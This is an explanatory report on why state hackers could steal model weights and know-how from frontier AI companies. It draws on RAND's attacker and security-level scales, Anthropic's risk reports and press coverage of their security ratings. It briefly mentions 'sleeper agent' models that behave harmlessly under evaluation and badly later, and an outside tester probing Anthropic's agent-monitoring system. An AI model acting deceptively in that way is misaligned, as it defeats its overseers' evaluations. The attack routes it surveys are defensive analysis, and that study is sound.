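# Why state hackers can penetrate frontier AI companies, and what that means for national security

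## Who are the attackers, and what would they want from an AI company?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, and the product is a set of computer files that anyone with the right hardware could run. Those files and the know-how behind them have commercial value and may also have military and intelligence value, so the companies must guard against foreign governments as well as criminals. RAND, a US research organisation, judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

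### Advanced persistent threats and criminal gangs

Security specialists call this kind of attacker an advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning a well-resourced group, usually working for a state, that gains covert access to a chosen target and keeps it for months or years. The official US definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the federal government. NIST defines an APT by its conduct and does not mention states. Under this definition, an APT has the skill and money to combine cyber, physical and deceptive methods, pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period, and adapts when defenders resist. It may want to steal information, to undermine part of the target's work, or only to hold a position from which it could do either later.

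A criminal gang could in principle meet that description, but gangs mostly want quick results. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the breaches that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. In criminal attacks, one group often breaks in and hands its access to a second group, which then runs the ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays). The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Spies stayed longer, with a median dwell time (how long an intruder is inside before someone notices) of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, remained for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder they can no longer tell how it got in.

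These figures cover only discovered intrusions. RAND wrote that most APTs persist for years before discovery, but the study it cites is about a related subject, zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them). Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the high-end state attacks they knew of never became public. The typical stay of a state intruder is therefore probably longer than 122 days, but nobody outside the intelligence services can measure how much longer.

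The two groups also differ in how much money they have, though public evidence on national budgets is old and patchy. RAND collected the available evidence: at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, an alleged $400 million to $800 million for North Korea, and a remark by then FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. How states spend may matter more than how much. A government that has already built a tool for breaking into a common piece of software can reuse it, so each further attack costs little. For this reason, RAND warned against judging a company's safety by the market price of a single attack.

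Governments also give their hackers legal cover and can intercept communications on national networks. Officers who break into a foreign company under orders, while working from their own country, have little reason to fear arrest and so don't need to hurry, unlike a criminal gang, which can lose everything in one police operation.

RAND's expert ratings score 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means at most a 20% chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security, and 5 means a chance above 80%. For finding and using a single zero-day, the class that includes crime syndicates scored 4, close to the 5 for state operations. The gap is wider for direct access to zero-days at scale, where crime syndicates scored 2, ordinary state operations 4 and top-priority state operations 5. A good gang may therefore find one way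 in, but a state can expect to have another when defenders close the first.

RAND's ratings for human agents hardly distinguish states from criminals on bribery, where crime syndicates and ordinary state operations both scored 4. The gap is wider for getting one's own candidate hired by the target, where syndicates scored 1, ordinary state operations 3 and top-priority ones 5. Some states already do something similar on a large scale. Mandiant separately tracks North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the median dwell time in that category was also 122 days. All of RAND's scores are rounded expert opinion, and the experts disagreed sharply about zero-days at scale and human intelligence, the two areas where the gap between gangs and states looks widest.

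### The stages of a long intrusion

Analysts often describe an attack as a chain because the intruder must complete several steps in order, starting with entry. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers most often got in through a software flaw (32% of intrusions), followed by phone calls in which they talked an employee into giving them access (11%). Email phishing, for years the standard method, had dropped to 6%.

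Next the intruder needs a **foothold**, meaning access that survives a restart or a password change. According to Kutscher, espionage groups prefer to put it on routers and on the appliances that let staff connect from home, because ordinary security software does not usually run there. From the foothold the intruder **spreads**, collecting passwords and higher privileges until it reaches machines that hold something valuable. It then finds and copies that material (**collection**) and finally moves the data out of the victim's systems (**exfiltration**).

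Real operations are messier than a fixed sequence of stages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 report, notes that a campaign usually chains several methods, sometimes in parallel. Stages can also merge or be skipped. An intruder who controls a router can read passwords and documents as they pass through it, and may never need to go further into the network. Someone who wants to sabotage a system doesn't need to take any data out. Discovery doesn't necessarily stop an APT either, since by NIST's definition it adapts and comes back.

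### What an AI company holds

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Computers adjust these numbers repeatedly during training to improve the model's performance, so the finished files contain the combined result of the computing power, the data and the researchers' methods. No other asset in the company combines all three. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both figures are out of date, but the gap between them explains the appeal of stealing weights, since a thief pays only to run the model and not to train it.

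Besides the weights, the thief needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. A developer can monitor how customers use its model, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

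The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's files take up terabytes, so copying them out takes time and leaves traces, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define **algorithmic insights** as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. Insights can be found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the report said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design used in today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. They ranked human intelligence, meaning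 spies and talkative employees, as the top threat to insights.

A country short of advanced chips can make up part of the shortfall by stealing such know-how, because better algorithms get more performance from each chip. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. The computing power used in frontier training grew about fivefold a year in the same period of rapid growth they describe, so what they call effective compute grew roughly fifteenfold a year.

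A state with strong AI laboratories has reason to steal both weights and insights, while a state without them would benefit mostly from weights. Even a buyer with no research programme can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model of one generation. An insight can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards, if the owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer the model. A spy who obtained it before it was published would not have had a model, but his country could have used the technique to improve any language model it went on to build. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

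**Unreleased internal models** are probably the weights a rival would most want. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that public attention goes to products such as ChatGPT, while the most advanced models are unreleased ones that are still being tested or are specialised to help with AI research. Stealing a research model could speed up a rival's own research as well as giving it a tool. The article also warns that foreign hackers could end up knowing more about the most advanced American systems than the US government does. The article is advocacy and offers no evidence that anyone has stolen such a model, but its logic is sound, because a model that customers can already rent is worth less to a thief than one whose abilities nobody outside the company has seen.

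**Customer data** is a more traditional target. People and organisations give AI systems confidential information, documents and code, and The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to work with defence contractors. An intelligence service would want these records for the same reasons it wants email. Neither of RAND's two reports covers this risk. The first focuses on weights and the second on insights, so a company could do well on RAND's scale and still expose its customers' data.

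Finally, an intruder might **alter the model** instead of stealing it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results when someone steals or changes a model's weights. Such changes can be hidden, at least in the laboratory, where researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behaved harmlessly under evaluation and badly later. An article in The Cipher Brief suggests that China could use such techniques against AI systems meant for US infrastructure or defence. This attacker must be able to change data, code or weights but does not need to copy terabytes out of the network, so controls that watch only outgoing traffic would miss the attack.

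### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How secure an AI company is depends on who is attacking it. In 2024 RAND proposed five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels for defenders (SL1 to SL5), with each level meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and added a parallel set of security levels for insights, meaning a company's know-how, so a company can be at different levels for its weights and its insights.

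| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateurs |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
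| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state support | One year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, with state support | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

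The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one of them. A capable gang that sends out untargeted attacks is running OC2 operations. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but RAND reserves OC5 for the handful that such a state cares about most. To know which class it needs to defend against, a company must guess how highly a foreign government ranks it as a target, and that ranking may change as the company's models improve.

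The budgets also leave out much of what a state contributes to an operation. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would cover little beyond salaries. The state already has the tools, networks and legal cover when the operation begins.

RAND described SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It wrote that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart their matching attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". That claim could be wrong, and even if it is right, some operations could succeed. RAND added that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. It based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts and on published cases, without testing a real system against a real OC5 team. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures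 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

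## How well are the leading companies protected today?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. That level is meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, so on this rating neither company could count on keeping out a capable state. Anthropic's own documents support much of this judgement, because the company has written since 2025 that its protections do not cover states that specifically target it. There is less public evidence about other companies.

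### The Financial Times rating

The Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company had yet responded to its requests for comment. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, an article for the Hindustan Times, attributed the rating to security reviews. Neither account names the reviewers or describes what access they had. RAND wrote the scale, but neither account attributes the rating to RAND. How much trust the rating deserves depends on whether the reviewers tested the companies' defences, interviewed staff or only read documents.

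The most specific judgement on the record came from Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has looked into how the companies protect themselves. She now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Rosen said that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that SL3 was itself well below what a company needs against a state like China. Her assessment is slightly harsher than "at or just below", which leaves open that one or both companies have reached SL3.

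The difference matters because a company below SL3 cannot be confident of stopping even criminals and insiders. But Gupta took the rating to mean that current protections can deter cybercriminals. Both can be true, since a company might stop nearly every criminal gang and still miss SL3 because it is vulnerable to a well-placed employee.

Anthropic told the newspaper it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wanted the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Because both women were arguing for a policy as well as describing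 the companies' defences, their statements should be checked against other evidence, but not dismissed.

The story came out in the same week as an NSA warning about encryption. US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some of the encryption standards that protect finance, communications and national security information. The NSA called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat", though it and other US officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. UDN reported that the NSA was concerned that an adversary who stole the discoveries, or made them through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

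The SL3 rating may not be much of a guide to how safe such discoveries are, because it concerns model weights. The size of the weights slows a thief down, but a mathematical method for breaking a cipher might fit in a few pages.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

The Next Web wrote in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (August 2026) that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's reports about its own safeguards. The public therefore knows more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but Anthropic's openness is not evidence that it is the weakest of them.

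Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is a stronger set for models that could significantly help someone planning a catastrophe. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, along with *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed which attackers it meant.

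Anthropic returned to the subject in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, and in a second risk report, published on 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July. The security blog ai.rud.is summarised the August report's security appendix in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The three documents compare as follows.

| Anthropic's report | Attackers covered | Attackers not covered | Reason given for the gap |
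|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic" insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to these attackers' ability to do harm |
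| February 2026 | Most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders | Defence would require investments beyond what Anthropic had achieved |
| August 2026, as summarised by ai.rud.is | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, and states with novel chains of zero-days | No frontier developer meets the higher bar, Anthropic included |

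The list of excluded attackers hardly changed in fifteen months, but Anthropic's reason for excluding them did. In 2025 the company argued that it didn't need to stop states. It had introduced ASL-3 mainly out of concern that people with basic technical training could use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it expected testing to confirm that a stolen model would add little to what a state could already do. That argument leaves out most of a state's reasons for stealing a model, such as catching up with US companies or using the model for espionage. By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped this argument and wrote that it had not yet achieved the necessary security.

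Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders count as basic. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic widened this exception on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, according to the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety rules (Anthropic, 2026). Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

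A company at SL3 can likely stop an insider with real access, but Anthropic does not promise that under ASL-3. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3, as Anthropic defines it, and still fall short of SL3, which fits Rosen's phrase "not even fully." In practice, Anthropic may have controls that would stop many such insiders.

The standard also became harder to check. Earlier versions of the policy combined broad goals with lists of required controls, and in May 2025 Anthropic published a table matching its measures to each criterion. In the February report, it said it had found the lists "overly rigid" and now used the ASL labels because they were descriptively useful. A company facing new kinds of attack has good reason to want that flexibility, but outsiders can no longer check the company against a list of requirements.

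Meanwhile, the models these protections guard improved. The August report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which The Next Web described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, previously Anthropic's strongest model. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as having no current plans to release it externally. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2 and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

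Anthropic is unsure how capable Model 2 is. According to Axios, the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer showed improvements. This uncertainty will also make it hard for the company to judge how much effort a foreign government would put into stealing the model.

Anthropic's advice to the whole industry is stricter than its own practice. According to thezvi's summary of the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers ensure the theft of weights does not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar for stopping advanced state attackers. Its claim about competitors is only an opinion, since it presumably cannot inspect their systems, and it looks less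 negligent if they share its failing. However, the claim is consistent with the Financial Times rating of OpenAI and with RAND's finding in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

### The controls Anthropic has described

Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 controls in October 2024 and called it non-binding. The plan included several clearance levels for staff, fake model weights as bait for intruders and regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. By May 2025 the company reported more than 100 new controls. Some matched the plan, such as bait systems and requiring a second person's approval for access to weights. The company also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the 5% to 10% range it had anticipated in its standard.

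In the February 2026 report it named ten notable controls, and ai.rud.is found the same ten in the August report. Half of them govern who can reach sensitive systems and from where:

- A second employee must approve each request for access to model weights.
- Staff log in with physical security keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture what an intruder needs.
- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems holding weights.
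- Powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful.
- Sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

The other five restrict software and data or watch for intruders. Employee devices run only approved programs, cloud rules prevent anyone from storing weights outside the company's security perimeter, and barriers between parts of the network make it harder for an intruder to move from a minor system to an important one. A central system collects logs and checks them for unusual activity. Egress limits cap how fast data can leave where weights are stored.

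This is a serious defence against ordinary criminals. A gang that got in through a software flaw or a deceived employee would still face several more barriers before it reached the weights. A state has more ways round them. Rules about software on employee laptops have no effect on a spy who has broken into a router, and Anthropic itself credited those rules only with blocking "less sophisticated malware". The approval rule means a spy must recruit or deceive two employees instead of one, which is a real obstacle but not an impossible one for an operation with a hundred staff.

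Egress limits are the most unusual control on the list, and Anthropic called them experimental in 2025. It expected to eventually set them low enough that even an intruder who had otherwise taken over much of the system would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before anyone noticed. In February 2026 it claimed only that the limits made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". That wording doesn't show that Anthropic had reached its goal, though it may have made more progress than it was willing to publish.

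A list of controls also does not show how consistently a company applies them. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some people or systems were exempt then. It withheld some detail about the approval rule from the February report. According to ai.rud.is, it also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls from the August report, without identifying which six. Readers who take the list at face value will therefore overrate the defences, and they cannot tell by how much.

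Claude's weights are stored in more than one place. Customers can use Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Versions for national security users run on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. In 2025 Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval rules, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. A thief needs only one copy, so a partner's compliance matters as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic protects less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, only to the ASL-2 baseline.

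Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, also includes "moonshot" projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that these goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had broadly achieved the substance of the first goal. It said it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and had studied which systems would take longest to adapt to working without any outside connection. The prototype lets the company find out how much such security would hamper its researchers' work, but it doesn't protect the weights of the models now in use.

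### What outsiders can check

Anthropic lets outsiders examine parts of its security. By May 2025 it held four certifications, including two widely used ones, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which an outside auditor checks that a company has suitable controls and follows them. These audits can catch carelessness, but the auditor does not spend a year trying to break in, as a foreign intelligence service might. Anthropic also hires penetration testers and pays people who report flaws. It wrote that early outside audits had led to "important suggestions" for its ASL-3 design, but did not say what they were.

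Outsiders can see secret material when a company agrees to it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Neither exercise concerned the theft of weights by a state, but a similar review of weight security would give outsiders much better evidence than they have now.

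Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how to choose reviewers and what access they get. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when The Next Web and thezvi wrote about it.

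An outside review matters because a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed for eleven months because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught.

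The February report came out during that time, and in August Anthropic admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other, similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. The filters do not protect weights, but the same company assesses both the filters and its defences against theft, where a control that failed without leaving a record would be just as hard to notice.

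Anthropic (2026) says it removes passages from its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, which is reasonable. However, the board, the trust and every full-time employee can read the complete version. A foreign service that has recruited one full-time employee can therefore read what independent experts cannot, so the redactions work best against attackers who have no one inside.

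A company can also redact more than it needs to. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the August draft for omissions. The Next Web reports that the model's review criticized Anthropic for completely removing an incident it could have described in general terms, and that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. The incident concerned an AI model's behavior, not a break-in. Anthropic's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but it did identify information that the public could have had.

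This secrecy makes claims of strength harder to believe than admissions of weakness. Anthropic has commercial reasons to appear secure, so outsiders can largely believe its statement that it cannot defend against advanced state attackers. Its claim to be highly protected against most other attackers needs support from tests, and the public knows the names of the tests but has seen few of the results. The Financial Times rating adds some support, but it may not be independent, since the reviewers may have relied partly on what Anthropic had already published.

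The public evidence on OpenAI is mainly that rating and Rosen's judgement, and the accounts of the story give no rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Although state attackers are "out of scope" for Anthropic, a state operation against it would face the same ten controls as a criminal one, and some such operations would probably fail. An outsider can be fairly confident that a determined state could succeed against Anthropic and somewhat less confident about OpenAI, but has little basis for saying how often an attack would work or exactly how far below SL3 either company is.

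## How could a state get in, and get the weights out?

A thief who wants a model's weights has to reach the machines that hold them and then move terabytes of data out. RAND's 2024 report dealt mostly with the first task. It listed 38 attack vectors, meaning routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a route if it found evidence that someone had used the route, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that remain secret. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere.

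RAND counted a route as feasible for a class of attacker if that class scored above 1 on a five-point scale, meaning it had a better than 20% chance of success. Of the 38 routes, 10 are feasible for amateurs (OC1), 15 for opportunistic professionals (OC2), 29 for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), 37 for ordinary state operations (OC4) and all 38 for a state's top-priority operations (OC5).

### The nine categories

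An attacker can exploit a flaw in the target's software to run unauthorised code on its machines. Even amateurs have a fair chance if the company is slow to install updates. Finding a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, takes more skill, and buying one costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. States can stockpile zero-days. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. Monitoring software and several layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50.

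Stolen credentials, such as passwords and encryption keys, let an intruder pass as a legitimate user. All four routes of this kind are open to every class of attacker. In 2015 attackers sent targeted emails to staff at a Ukrainian power company, collected their credentials and gained control of part of the country's grid. Experts warned RAND about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in legal, administrative or operations roles reach sensitive material in an emergency. This access bypasses several defences at once, and some of the people who hold it have little technical training.

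It is harder to undermine the encryption, login and permission systems that control access. The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach did this by forging the digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepts as proof of identity. Crime syndicates cannot use one method in this category, which is to plant a deliberate weakness in a security product. The CIA and German intelligence did it by secretly owning Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices. For breaking encryption or authentication, RAND gave syndicates a 2 and both classes of state operation a 3. Those scores may already be too low if the code-breaking discoveries that US officials attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic are as serious as the NSA suggested.

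An attacker can sometimes bypass the main security system through a gap the company has left elsewhere, such as a wrong setting, a forgotten copy of the data or an older way of logging in. In 2021 a misconfigured server exposed credentials for the internal systems of Verkada, a security-camera company, and gave outsiders access to customers' private data. RAND gave syndicates a 3 for finding a less secure copy, and gave both classes of state operation a 5.

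Five routes are specific to AI. Three are flaws in the software that runs models, tampered components, and prompts that make a system execute code. Syndicates scored 4 on each. The other two use the model's answers, either to calculate its weights (model extraction) or to train another model (distillation). No class scored above 3 on either. Extraction has partly worked. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers recovered the exact final layer of a model.

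The remaining four categories lie largely outside ordinary cybersecurity. One covers hard-to-reach data and networks. An attacker may tap a line, cross into a network with no outside connection, or use a side channel, meaning a signal such as radiation that equipment gives off as it works. Wiretaps scored 2 for syndicates, 4 for ordinary state operations and 5 for top-priority ones, which fits governments' access to national networks. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an experiment called Hermes, in which researchers rebuilt a neural network without loss just by recording the traffic between a computer and its AI chip.

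Physical access covers seven routes, from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site. Anyone, not just a government, can plant a device, since a USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a computer sells for $180. But states can do so on a larger scale. According to a 2013 newspaper report that RAND cites, US spy agencies had planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants".

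In a supply-chain attack, the intruder gets in through something or someone the victim relies on, such as equipment, outside code or a supplier with access. The attackers who stole customer data from the US retailer Target first broke into the company that maintained its heating and ventilation, then used that company's access to Target's network.

The last category is human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, getting the attacker's own candidate hired, pressure on the whole organisation, and access that the organisation itself approves. The North Korean IT workers whom Mandiant tracks are a documented case of a state getting its candidates hired.

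### Where states differ from gangs

The table shows how many routes in each category an attacker class scored 4 or 5 on, meaning a chance of success of about 60% or better. It also lists the routes closed to OC3 (a score of 1).

| Category | Routes | OC3: score 4–5 | OC4: score 4–5 | OC5: score 4–5 | Closed to OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | None |
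| Undermining access control | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Deliberate backdoors |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | None |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Model extraction |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Side channels |
| Physical access | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Evading entry controls, defeating hardware protection, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | None |
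| Human intelligence | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Candidate placement, organisational leverage |
| **All** | **38** | **13** | **18** | **29** | **Nine routes** |

In its text, RAND counts eight routes that are open to states but closed to OC3, while its table of scores shows nine. The extra route may be military takeover, which scored only 1 for ordinary state operations and 2 for top-priority ones.

An ordinary state operation has good odds on five more routes than a syndicate, and a top-priority one has good odds on eleven more than that. Six of those eleven involve people or buildings, so a company that had fixed its software but neglected hiring and office security would still be exposed where the strongest attackers have their clearest advantage.

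Gangs and insiders already score well on ordinary intrusion, with a 5 for both social engineering (tricking staff) and widening their access once inside. Ordinary state operations mostly add reliability, plus a few methods that need a government's resources.

### How RAND made the estimates

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; six government national security specialists; six security experts from industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies; and two insider-threat specialists. More than half had therefore worked at a frontier AI company, but probably far fewer knew first-hand how a state plans a top-priority operation.

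The experts first gave their estimates. RAND then showed them provisional scores, collected objections and held workshops where experts debated the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published figures are not true averages. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion.

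RAND also rejected any claim that a class of attacker could not use a route if known cases showed otherwise. This is sensible, but public cases can correct only estimates that are too low, so the rule may have pushed some scores up.

But states may have methods that outsiders don't know about. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it, but it did not become public until the late 1980s. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret. Weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services were willing to use state power against local companies.

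The experts agreed fairly well about the software, credential and access-control routes, but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-reach networks. Seven of the nine routes closed to gangs are in those disputed categories. The experts also agreed more about less capable attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about states. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about AI-specific attacks, and RAND warned that all five attacks of this kind could change very rapidly.

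The scores are also for a company with only basic security (SL1), and an attack counts as successful if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores therefore don't show by themselves whether a state could steal the weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's physical security keys, for example, should make it much harder to trick staff out of their logins than the score of 5 for social engineering suggests. Each score is also for the most capable attacker in its class, so a typical gang would do worse than the OC3 figures.

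### Why know-how is harder to contain

In a report published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for algorithmic insights and identified 44 routes, again in nine categories. They consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. The experts answered yes or no when asked whether a route was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale, so the results are coarser than the 2024 scores.

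The experts rated human intelligence gathering and the exploitation of weak procedures as highly feasible for every attacker class, including amateurs. For stealing weights, all five human routes had scored only 1 for OC1 and OC2. The two sets of ratings used different methods, but the contrast makes sense because an amateur is unlikely to persuade an engineer to copy several terabytes of files, yet may well hear a careless remark at a conference.

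A company can let staff use its weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, but staff can't use an insight without knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it. Protecting two of these does little good if an attacker can get the recipe from the third.

How exposed an insight is depends on its size, how many people need it, where it exists and what outsiders can see. Some insights can leak without any intrusion. For example, once a company sells a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, competitors can observe the general idea and try to reproduce it. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

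A more capable model usually has a larger weights file, which takes longer to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no such pattern with insights. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge so that fewer people have all of it, though this slows ordinary research.

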